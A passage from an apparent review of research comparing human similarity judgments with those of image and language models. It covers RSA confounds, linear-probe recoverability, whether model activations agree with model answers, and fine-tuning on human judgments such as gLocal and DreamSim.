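| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

AligNet had already trained the "human-aligned" versions on human similarity data. Context improved every model by about 7 to 10 percentage points, and for most models this gain was larger than the gain from the fit without context. The paper's headline figure of "up to 15%" is a relative gain, equal to about 9 points for the human-aligned models.

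The way Born and colleagues built the triplets probably makes context look more important than it is. The rejected picture in each triplet is one that the participant found less like the query than the two chosen pictures. A model can therefore answer by measuring each picture's similarity to the query, without working out how the three pictures relate to one another. The formula allows this because, if A_c keeps only the direction of the query's embedding, the similarity becomes (x_i · c)(x_j · c), which is normally highest for the two pictures closest to the query. The models without context never received the query, so they lacked the information that decided the answer.

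Born and colleagues acknowledge that people never judged whether the two chosen pictures were more similar to each other than to the rejected one. A baseline that only compared each picture with the query would show how much of the gain comes from a real shift in similarity. The result still confirms that a fixed embedding leaves out something that affects people's choices.

### Ratings of figurative language

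Even when the task stays the same, the conclusion can depend on how researchers summarize the answers. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm, jokes and Gen Z slang. Half were ordinary examples, such as "bite the bullet", and half altered versions, such as "eat the bullet". Several language models and 211 students rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how positive or how loud each one is. Each student rated about 32 sentences.

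The researchers calculated two scores from these ratings. For the "surface" score, they averaged the ratings over all the sentences in a category (giving 40 averages for the idioms, for example) and correlated the model's averages with people's. For the pattern score, they used the 40 ratings to compute the distances between sentences, then applied RSA to those distances.

These scores can differ. Suppose the only question is how positive three idioms are, and people rate them 9, 8 and 1 while a model rates them 9, 1 and 8. Both averages are 6, so the surface score would miss the disagreement. But people's ratings put the first two idioms close together, while the model's put the first close to the third.

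| | Surface score | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that models can give humanlike answers while organizing meaning differently underneath. Their data don't show this, because both scores come from the same ratings and the study doesn't examine the models' activations. The surface score also averages over 20 sentences at a time, which removes much of the noise, while the pattern score depends on single sentences. The pattern score would therefore probably be somewhat lower even if the model and people differed only by random noise.

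The models' pattern scores should be compared with the score between two groups of people, but the paper gives conflicting figures for that score, 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. If the lower range is correct, GPT-4 and Gemma are not far behind people. The results for idioms and slang are more informative, since the models generally scored lower on them than on plain sentences. Larger Gemma models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, were not consistently better.

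The table shows results for a prompt that required a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason. The study also tested a simpler prompt that asked only for a rating. The pattern scores of GPT-4, Gemma and Mistral differed by at most 0.04 between the two prompts, but Llama's rose from 0.19 to 0.49 with the simpler one. Llama was the smallest model in the study, and one prompt gives a poor estimate of how such a model's judgments compare with people's.

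## Do a model's internal activations agree with the answers it gives?

Llama 3.2 3B's sensitivity to the prompt suggests that a model's answers depend on more than how it organizes concepts. Psychologists have to infer a person's concepts from their answers, but researchers can also read an open model's activations and check whether they agree with its answers.

### Why the two can differ

A model's activations may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Suppose a small model's activations place "cat" much nearer to "dog" than to "car". To answer "Which is more like cat: dog or car?", the model also has to work out what the question asks, compare the options and reply with one of them. If it repeats whichever option came first, its answers will be no better than guessing, even though its activations separate animals from vehicles.

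Evidence that a model's activations can disagree with its answers comes from factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They ranked the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, and again with a linear classifier trained on the activations for other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the model's output did. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. As with any probe, the classifier may combine information in ways the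 model never does.

Multimodal models have a similar gap. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models on questions about the style of artworks. On a third of the questions, the information needed for the right answer was present inside the model but didn't reach the output. They also found that the activations got better at separating the objects in a picture over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and then got much worse, probably because the later layers prepare the text of the reply.

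The answers can also reflect processing that the recorded activations miss. Researchers usually record the activations for "cat", "rat" and "meow" by giving the model each word separately, so the activations for "cat" can't depend on the other two words. A prompt that asks for a similarity judgment contains all three words, so the model can relate them to one another. A model can also write out many steps of reasoning before it answers, and the distances between activations in any single layer don't capture those steps.

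### The same models read both ways

Linhardt and colleagues compared models' activations and answers on the same triplets. Their human data come from the three-terms task, in which 1,322 people judged anchored triplets of words. Each triplet had at least 17 judgments, and the researchers dropped triplets with tied votes. Of the 32 models, 17 had only been trained to predict text and 15 had also been instruction-tuned. The table shows how often some of the models matched the majority of people. The activation scores come from each model's best layer, and only the instruction-tuned models had to answer prompts.

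| Model | Activations, before tuning | Activations, after tuning | Answers, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM 450M | 82% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 78% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 81% | 69% |
| Minitron 4B | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
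| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The activations of the tuned models all scored between 77% and 82%, whatever the model's size. An average person scores 82%, a prediction based on the Lancaster ratings of words on senses and movement scores 74%, and guessing gives 50%. The models' answers, however, improved steadily with size. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered no better than chance, although their activations came within two points of an average person's score.

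The format of the replies explains this gap only for OpenELM. Only 1% of Llama 3.2 1B's replies and 4% of Qwen 2.5 0.5B's were invalid. The order of the options explains part of the gap. In the dataset's original order, the word people preferred comes first in 70% of the triplets, so a model that always picked the first option would score 70%. Reversing the order made a large difference only for the smaller Qwen models, which suggests that they relied partly on position. Randomizing the order, as Linhardt and colleagues did, lowers the score of a model that always picks the first option to 50%.

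Instruction tuning brought some models' activations much closer to people. Of the 14 models available both with and without tuning, Minitron 4B and the four Qwen models gained between 11 and 19 points, Gemma 2 9B gained five, and the other eight changed by two points or less. Tuning can therefore change a model's representations as well as make its answers less noisy, though not in every family. Part of the gain may come from the input, because only the tuned models received each word inside a chat message. A linear probe on the untuned Qwen models would help show whether they already had the relevant distinctions but gave them the wrong weights.

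The best layer also varied between models. In OpenELM 1.1B, agreement with people rose almost steadily until the last third of the network. In the untuned Gemma 2 2B it had two peaks, and tuning largely flattened this pattern in the Gemma models. The highest scores often came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but in some models a single attention layer, which mixes in information from other words, did best. A study that measured every model at the same relative depth could therefore rank models differently from one that searched for each model's best layer.

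Linhardt and colleagues suggest, from only a few examples, that people sometimes judge similarity by association where models judge it by type. For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but the activations of all 17 untuned models favoured "rat". People also matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models matched it with "dishwasher".

They also suggest that a model's score from activations may be an approximate upper limit on its score from answers. None of the 15 tuned models exceeded that limit by more than a point, but a model that reasons before answering did. Linhardt and colleagues tested two small models that developers had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and let them write up to 2,000 tokens before choosing. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 71% from its activations and 80% from its answers, despite giving no valid answer on 7% of the triplets. These models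 were built on versions of Qwen trained for mathematics, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result fits the idea that a model can work out a similarity between concepts whose activations aren't close in any of its layers.

### Answers compared directly with hidden layers

Equal scores don't show that a model's activations and answers agree with each other. Both readouts of Qwen 2.5 7B matched people on 79% of triplets. If they erred on different triplets, they would disagree with each other on up to 42% of them. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured the agreement directly, leaving people out of the comparison. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns, using two tasks:

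- **Forced choice.** The model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 such trials, so every other noun appeared as an option exactly once.
- **Free association.** The model gave five single-word associations for a noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

Both tasks produced a list of chosen words for each noun, and two nouns count as more similar the more their lists overlap. If "dog" and "wolf" each had 600 chosen words and shared 150 of them, their cosine similarity would be 150/600 = 0.25. The researchers also gave less weight to words that the model chose for many nouns. They used RSA to compare these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' activations at every layer, across 500,000 pairs of nouns. The table shows the correlations averaged over models, layers and four ways of presenting the nouns.

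| Similarities compared with a model's hidden layers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choices matched the hidden layers much better than free associations did, probably because the answers for different nouns overlapped more. Both tasks gave a little over 600 usable answers per noun, but the free associations included only about 22 different words per noun on average, because the model kept repeating itself. Two lists of 22 words drawn from a large vocabulary often share nothing, even if the nouns are related. The properties that people list for swans and ducks have the same problem. Consistent with this explanation, the match for free association improved when the researchers compressed the data to fewer dimensions,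 which reduces the effect of rare words. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that free association draws on different concepts.

Even forced choices give only a partial view of the hidden layers. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that their correlation of 0.43 is about 58% of the 0.74 reached by the other models' layers. Squaring the correlations makes the gap look wider, at about 18% of the variance shared versus 55%. But the other models have an advantage because the researchers read their activations in the same way as the target model's. The average also includes layers that may have little to do with the answers.

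The answers do contain information specific to each model. A classifier given only the similarities from forced choices identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. But adding forced choices to a regression that already included fastText, BERT and the other models' layers raised the explained variance in a model's hidden similarities only from 57% to about 59%. So most of what can be predicted about a model's arrangement of nouns is common to all eight models.

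How well a model's activations matched its answers depended on the text around each noun. When the researchers put a noun into a question about its meaning, or into the instructions for one of the tasks, its activations matched the forced choices best about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged its activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the match was weaker and peaked about 72% of the way through. This may be because a noun can have several senses in ordinary sentences, and its activations also reflect the topic of each sentence. The average correlation between activations and forced choices ranged from 0.08 to 0.55 across models and ways of presenting the nouns.

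### How the readout changes a ranking

Linhardt and colleagues' data show that the choice of readout, activations or answers, can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3.2 1B is slightly closer to people than Phi-3.5-mini when measured by activations (80% to 77%), but much further from them when measured by answers (48% to 78%). The models, triplets and human judgments are the same in both comparisons, so only the readout can explain the reversal.

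The same problem makes it hard to compare separate studies. Studdiford and colleagues, who measured only answers, found that larger models agreed with people more when size was considered on its own. Linhardt and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect on activations but a clear effect on answers. The difference between measuring answers and measuring activations is a plausible reason for the apparent conflict, though the studies also used different words, human data and scores. Studdiford and colleagues' agreement scores also correlated at 0.68 with results on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Agreement measured from answers may therefore partly reflect that skill, although the correlation with a test of general knowledge was about as high (0.71).

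A claim such as "small models organize concepts as people do" is therefore incomplete unless the researchers specify whether they measured the model's activations or its answers, and how. For activations, they need to report the layer, the text around the word, and whether they fitted a transformation. For answers, they need to report the prompt, the sampling settings, and how they treated invalid replies.

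### Which readout should researchers prefer?

Studdiford and colleagues argue for comparing answers because people and models can take the same test, and researchers don't have to choose which layer's activations to use. Answers are also what matter to a developer who wants to replace human raters with a model.

Models and people rarely take quite the same test. When Linhardt and colleagues gave models the question in the wording people had received, most scored close to zero because they didn't reply with just the word, as the scoring required. Schiekiera and colleagues had to ask again whenever a reply broke the rules, which raised the share of valid forced choices from 85% to 96%. A reasoning model that writes 2,000 tokens is also doing something different from a person who picks the odd one out of three photographs in under three seconds.

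The main argument for using activations is that they depend less on how well a model follows instructions. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare the problem to testing young children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on reasoning, word prediction and grammar. To test grammar, for example, they asked the models which of two sentences was more correct, and separately checked which sentence the models gave a higher probability, which is less demanding. Models generally did better on the less demanding version of a task, and the gap was smaller for larger models in three of the four kinds of task. None of the tasks involved similarity, but Linhardt and colleagues' small models show the same pattern.

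Hu and Frank's less demanding tests used the probabilities of possible outputs, not activations. A triplet test could likewise compare the probabilities a model gives to "dog" and "car" as replies. This would avoid invalid replies, and nobody would have to choose a layer. It would not correct for a model misunderstanding the question or favouring the first option.

The case for using activations is strongest for small models and for models without instruction tuning, because their answers reveal little about their concepts. It is weaker for larger models, since results from activations and answers differed by at most a point in the tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For those models, it matters more whether the answers depend on the arrangement that researchers find in the activations. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest testing this by changing or removing particular activations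 and checking whether the model's choices shift as predicted.

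## Can a high score arise without a shared way of representing things?

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network and a person can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. This can happen across a whole set of items, so a model can score highly without representing things as people do. The score also depends on which items researchers choose and how freely they fit the model to the human data.

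### When different features lead to the same choice

Suppose one system compares objects only by shininess and another only by shape. A balloon and a light bulb are both shiny and round, while a dog is neither, so both systems pick the dog as the odd one out. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. It occurs when two features are confounded, meaning that items alike in one also tend to be alike in the other.

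Their simplest demonstration uses two systems with known formulas. One bases similarity on the straight-line distance between two items, and the other on the angle between them, as cosine similarity does. The table applies both rules to invented coordinates.

| Items | Closest pair by distance | Closest pair by angle |
|---|---|---|
| Birds at (1, 4) and (2, 5), bicycle at (5, 1) | the two birds | the two birds |
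| Dogs at (1, 1) and (1, 2), airplane at (4, 4) | the two dogs | the dog at (1, 1) and the airplane |

The dog at (1, 1) and the airplane are far apart but lie in the same direction, so they are identical when compared by angle. A researcher who tested only birds and bicycles would conclude that the two systems work alike. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test items a modulation effect.

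They then produced the same effects in image networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on small photographs from ten categories, and other copies on the same photographs with one pixel changed, where the pixel's position indicated the category. These other copies classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was there and about as well as guessing when it was not, so they had learned to find the pixel and nothing useful about the objects in the photographs.

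In one version, the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as similar. The RSA score between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one was then close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the researchers placed the pixels without regard to those similarities, or tested the networks on photographs without the pixels. The same method, with a small patch instead of a pixel, produced a network that matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques as well as an ordinary network did.

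In these experiments the researchers arranged the confound to match the system they wanted to imitate, which wouldn't happen by accident. Their last experiment is closer to real conditions. They placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, with living things near the bottom of the picture, other things near the top, and faces closer to one another than to bodies. This was enough for a pixel-reading network to match human brain recordings as closely as a network trained on natural pictures did. Natural photographs contain a similar hierarchy, since a dog resembles a cat more than an airplane in shape, colour and texture. A network that used only texture could therefore score well.

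This is good evidence that a high RSA score doesn't establish which features a system uses, but weaker evidence that published scores are misleading. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has identified the natural confound behind those scores. Their experiments compared networks with one another and with brain recordings, not with people's judgments, although the argument applies to any similarity table.

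The usual remedy is to control the stimuli. If we suspect a network relies on shininess, we can add a matte balloon and a shiny box. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that researchers need to change images in this way before using RSA to compare networks with people. This works only for features that researchers have thought of. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes unknown confounds from complex pictures.

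Another reply is that a representation is nothing more than its table of similarities. Some philosophers hold that a mental state gets its content from its relations to other states, so two systems with the same relations represent the world alike by definition. Even on this view, the agreement would depend on which items we test. And to predict how a model will treat a matte balloon, we need to know whether it uses shine or shape.

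### When equivalent systems look different

The choice of stimuli can also make two systems look different when they do the same job. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with a network of four units that represents the direction of an arrow on a clock face. Each unit responds most to one direction, less as the arrow turns away from it, and not at all when the arrow is 90 degrees or more away.

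If the units prefer 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, an arrow at 12 produces the responses (1, 0, 0, 0) and an arrow at 3 produces (0, 1, 0, 0). Their dot product is 0 because no unit responds to both arrows. If every preferred direction is turned by 45 degrees, each arrow falls halfway between two units, which both respond at 0.71. One unit now responds to both arrows, so their dot product is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. The arrow's direction can be recovered perfectly from either network, but the two networks have different similarity tables.

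The same thing happened in networks that learned from pictures. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce one handwritten character at 180 different rotations. The further apart two networks' preferred directions were, the lower the CKA score between them (r = −0.91). How well a network reproduced the character was almost uncorrelated with its preferred directions (r = 0.03).

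Adding units reduces the problem. In the clock example, the similarity of two arrows can vary by 0.5 with four units but only by about 0.10 with eight. But some training methods leave a larger network with only four distinct directions. The argument also assumes that every rotation matters equally, which is false for tasks such as telling a 6 from a 9. So for everyday photographs, the argument is mainly a reason not to treat a low score as proof of different abilities.

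### The same abilities with different similarities

Even without confounds, the similarities between a network's representations can be a poor guide to what it can do. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024) trained networks on statistically independent features. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. The network had to report an easy feature, the value of one particular entry, and a hard one, whether the number of ones among four other entries was odd.

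The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activations just before the output than the hard one did. A plot of the two directions in which the activations varied most showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly reflected the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the inputs also accounted for less of the variation than equally difficult features present in 50%.

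The bias doesn't always favour the feature that is easiest to learn. When image networks learned to report colour, texture and shape, colour dominated in plain convolutional networks. Shape dominated in ResNets, whose connections skip over layers, although colour was still the easiest feature to learn. A feature's strength therefore depends on details of the network and its training that have little to do with how well the network uses that feature.

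An invented example with two features shows why this matters for comparisons with people. Networks A and B always report correctly whether a thing is large and whether it is alive. A represents size as +3 or −3 and life as +1 or −1, while B represents size as +1 or −1 and life as +3 or −3. Network C represents size as +3 or −3 and has no information about life. The table gives the squared distances between four things.

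| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant and bus (both large) | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| mouse and thimble (both small) | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| elephant and mouse (both alive) | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| bus and thimble (neither alive) | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| elephant and thimble | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| mouse and bus | 40 | 40 | 36 |

Networks A and B can do exactly the same things, but the rank correlation between their tables is 0.50. Network C can't distinguish a mouse from a thimble, yet its table correlates with A's at 0.87. If people's similarities looked like A's, RSA would rank C above B, even though B distinguishes mice from thimbles, as people do.

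In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) explain mathematically why training can lead to different arrangements. They study networks that only multiply the input by two weight matrices, W₁ and then W₂. For an input x, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. If Q divides the size feature by three and triples the life feature, it turns network A into network B.

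Braun and colleagues prove that a network can solve such a task with almost any arrangement of the items in its hidden layer. Similarly, in a more realistic network that recognizes handwritten digits, they changed the activations for 1,024 digits until the plotted points looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

They also offer a reason why real systems might end up with similar arrangements. Suppose a feature has strength a in the hidden layer and the next layer multiplies it by b, where ab = 1 so that the output is right. If the weights have small random errors, the expected error in the output grows with a² + b², provided the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled. This sum is about 9.1 when a = 3 and b = 1/3, but only 2 when a = b = 1. Noise in the weights therefore favours one strength for each feature, and so one similarity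 table, which the task determines. Good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs don't narrow the choice in this way.

How much this reply helps depends on whether brains and trained models are under such pressure. Both plausibly are, since connections between neurons fluctuate and developers often train networks in ways that favour small weights. But Braun and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume this without evidence. Pressure to keep weights small and pressure to resist noise in them can also lead to different tables for the same task, so two systems need not agree even if both are under pressure.

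### Why a linear probe makes models harder to tell apart

A linear probe can turn network A's similarities into network B's, and B's into A's, so a good score after probing can't show which network is more like a person.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this is for the THINGS choices. In a real study nobody knows which model is right, so they simulated studies in which they did know. They used 20 image models and repeated this procedure with each one as the "true" model:

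1. They fitted a probe to 4.5 million human choices, so that the model imitated people as well as it could.
2. They adjusted the randomness of its choices to match the human noise ceiling, which they estimated at 67.8%.
3. They had this fitted model answer new triplets, as if it were a group of participants.
4. They gave these answers to all 20 models, fitted a new probe to each from scratch, and scored the models on objects they had not used for fitting.

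Avitan and Golan tested whether the method could identify which of 20 models had produced a set of simulated answers. The true model should score highest, and guessing would pick it 5% of the time. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 amounts of data. With a few thousand triplets, the method found the true model less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000 triplets, less than half the time. With 4.2 million triplets, about as many as people have ever answered for THINGS, it was right less than 80% of the time, and accuracy had levelled off.

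The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP, built on a ResNet-50, repeatedly scored highest on answers that another model had produced. Avitan and Golan suspected that models with more units had an advantage because their probes had more adjustable numbers, but giving every model the same 500 dimensions didn't help. Even the type of model was hard to identify. After they added ten more models, the method picked one with the right kind of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) only 73.7% of the time.

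Better prediction made the models harder to tell apart because it removed disagreements between them. For example, if network A groups an elephant with a bus because both are large, and network B groups the elephant with a mouse, one of them must be wrong about what people choose. After fitting, both networks make the same choice as people, so this triplet no longer distinguishes them.

That explains ties, but the true model often lost. The most likely reason is Avitan and Golan's penalty, which discourages a probe from doing more than rescaling all the activations equally. A model whose raw similarities are already close to people's needs only a small change, but one that starts further away needs a large change. The probe has to learn that change again from noisy answers, even when the answers came from an earlier fit of the same model. Consistent with this, a model was harder to recover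 the more the first probe had changed its similarities. Models whose fitted activations spread over many dimensions were also harder to recover.

The 80% figure counts a simulation as a failure even if the true model came second, and 16 of the 20 models came first or second on average when they had produced the answers. The figure would also be different for another set of models. But the simulations were easier than reality, because the true model was always among the candidates. No image model is a person, so a study of people's real choices can at best find the closest candidate. A half-point lead on THINGS after probing, such as ViT-G/14's over CLIP ViT-L/14, is therefore very weak evidence that one model represents objects more as people do.

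### Less flexible fits

One obvious response is to give the probe less freedom. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with no probe, with one weight per unit, with a probe that reduces the activations to ten dimensions, and with the full probe. As the fit became more flexible, the models predicted people's choices better, but the method recovered the true model less often.

The best setting depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to predict people's answers should use the flexible probe, since it doesn't matter why the prediction works. A scientist who wants to know which model resembles the mind may do better with a restricted one. But in each simulation the researchers had restricted the true model's probe in the same way. If people's similarities differ from a model's raw activations in a way that only a full probe can correct, using a restricted probe would lead the scientist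 to reject a model that contains the right distinctions.

Avitan and Golan recommend running such simulations before trusting a comparison, to check whether the planned data and fitting method could identify the right model. They also suggest limiting the probe in ways that reflect how people differ, or allowing only positive values, as SPoSE does, so that features can't cancel out.

### When measures rank models differently

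The flaws in each measure of how closely models resemble people would matter less if all the measures ranked models in the same order. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) checked whether they do in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* They took most of their data from Brain-Score, a collection of tests of how well image models match brain recordings and behaviour. They added the odd-one-out scores from Muttenthaler and colleagues, and a measure of whether models and people attend to the same parts of a picture.

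Rank correlations across the 42 models with scores on every measure showed that similar measures mostly agreed with each other, except for the odd-one-out scores. These scores measure behaviour, but they correlated more with how well a model predicts area V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, than with other measures of behaviour or with how well it predicts the inferior temporal cortex. This is surprising, because V1 responds to simple features such as edges, while the odd-one-out task is about whole objects. The attention measure had no significant correlation with any other measure, although with only 42 models and a correction for many comparisons, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant.

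In a larger comparison of 80 models on 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if all the measures are sound, likeness to human perception has several dimensions. The low correlations could also mean that some measures are noisy or flawed, and the data can't rule this out.

An overall score can hide how well a model matches the brain, and why. Brain-Score averages a model's results for behaviour and for the brain, and the two models with the highest averages ranked only 71st and 75th on the brain. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), a philosophical analysis of RSA, argues that different similarity measures match networks to the brain through different mechanisms, and that RSA doesn't show which of these matters for recognizing objects.

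### Tests under new conditions

Testing under new conditions can separate models that have the same score, but averaging more measures can't settle which features a model uses. The pixel-reading networks, for example, failed once the pixels were removed. A probe fitted to photographs of objects could likewise be scored on drawings, or on kinds of object absent from the fitting data, where the choices used to fit the probe help the model less. Avitan and Golan expect even better separation from triplets that researchers choose because the candidate models' predictions differ.

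The most informative triplets depend on a distinction that one of the models lacks, because no reweighting can supply it. Suppose people see an elephant, a mouse and a thimble, and pick the thimble as the odd one out because it isn't alive. Without a probe, network A picks the elephant and network B picks the thimble, but a probe can change A's choice to the thimble. Network C picks the elephant with any probe, because its activations for the mouse and the thimble are identical.

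## What happens when models are trained on human similarity judgments?

Researchers usually fit a linear probe to human choices to score a model, but they can keep the transformed activations and use them for other tasks, such as recognizing a new kind of object from a few examples. They can also change the network's own weights to make its similarities more like people's. Both approaches raise agreement with people on the kind of judgment used for training. Their effect on the model's other abilities depends on which judgments the researchers use and how much of the original representation they preserve.

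### Rearranging broad categories without losing detail

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, started with a "naive transform", which is much the same as the linear probe described earlier, with a penalty on large entries in the matrix W. It raised CLIP ViT-L/14's odd-one-out accuracy from 46.7% to 60.1%. But the transform also reduced a classifier's average accuracy from 67.7% to 47.6% when the classifier had to learn new categories from five labelled pictures each.

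The damage occurs because people's choices in THINGS mainly reflect broad categories and leave out finer distinctions. Each kind of object appears in a single photograph, and most triplets combine unrelated things. Suppose a network has one unit for "animal", one for "vehicle" and one for "long ears", and produces (1, 0, 1) for a beagle and (1, 0, 0) for a terrier. If nothing else in the human data has long ears, the third unit never affects which pair is closest. The penalty then shrinks that unit's weight to zero, and the two dogs' representations become identical.

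A different penalty avoids this by pulling W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which would rescale all the activations equally. If the human choices give the animal and vehicle units a weight of 2, the ear unit also ends up with a weight of 2, and the dogs stay distinct.

The gLocal transform, named for its global and local parts, adds a second safeguard. The researchers computed the cosine similarity s between each ImageNet picture and every other, and turned these similarities into probabilities:

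p_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

They did this before and after the transformation and penalized the difference. When the constant τ is small, close neighbours count far more than distant pictures. Suppose a picture of a beagle has a similarity of 0.9 to a terrier, 0.7 to a cat and 0.2 to a car, and τ is 0.1. Moving the car from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the penalty by only 0.004, but moving the terrier from 0.9 to 0.7 raises it by 0.33. The transformation can therefore rearrange distant things to fit people's choices, as long as it leaves close neighbours alone. The full quantity to minimize is

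(1 − α) × L_global + α × L_local + λ × ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is the average negative log probability of the human choices, L_local is the penalty on changed neighbours, and α sets the balance between them. In the last term, I is the identity matrix, c is the average of W's diagonal entries, and λ sets the term's weight.

Muttenthaler and colleagues checked whether each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour after the transform. Only 12.2% did with the naive transform, compared with 73.7% with the identity penalty alone and 76.3% with gLocal, so most of the improvement comes from the identity penalty. The table shows the effect on two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, one from OpenAI and one trained on two billion captioned pictures from LAION.

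| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI version** | | | |
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Learning from five examples | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| **LAION version** | | | |
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy | 47.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Learning from five examples | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |
| Anomaly detection | 94.8% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

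In anomaly detection, the model receives pictures of one category, such as cats, and must flag pictures of anything else. The score is the chance that it rates a random non-cat as more unusual than a random cat. The naive transform improved this score for the OpenAI version, so the transform doesn't damage every ability. Anomaly detection depends on keeping categories apart, while learning from a few examples often requires finer distinctions.

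The average gain in learning from five examples is small, but larger for broad categories. One test, Entity-13, groups ImageNet's categories into 13 broad ones and uses different subcategories for training and testing. GLocal raised the OpenAI version's accuracy on it from 65.3% to 71.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower categories, the OpenAI version gained less than a point and the LAION version lost about half a point. ImageNet classifiers improved on the broad categories but hardly at all elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks may lack the concepts people use to organize objects, in which case reweighting can't help.

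### Training on differences within a category

For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues collected judgments about details that THINGS leaves out, such as pose, layout, colour and the number of objects. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100,000 triplets of pictures, with one prompt per triplet. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose which of two pictures was more like the third. The researchers dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed, and kept the 20,019 with at least six unanimous votes as the NIGHTS dataset. Because of the filter, a perfect model could score 100%, so scores on NIGHTS are not comparable with those on THINGS.

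They then tuned three image models, CLIP, an open copy of it called OpenCLIP, and the self-supervised DINO, and joined their activations together. Each training step reduced

max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected picture − distance to the chosen picture))

If the picture people chose is at a distance of 0.30 from the reference and the rejected one is at 0.32, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the network. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, amounting to about 0.67% of each model's parameters. The combined model agreed with people on 90.8% of triplets before tuning and 96.2% after it. Training only a small network on top of the fixed activations gave 93.4% agreement.

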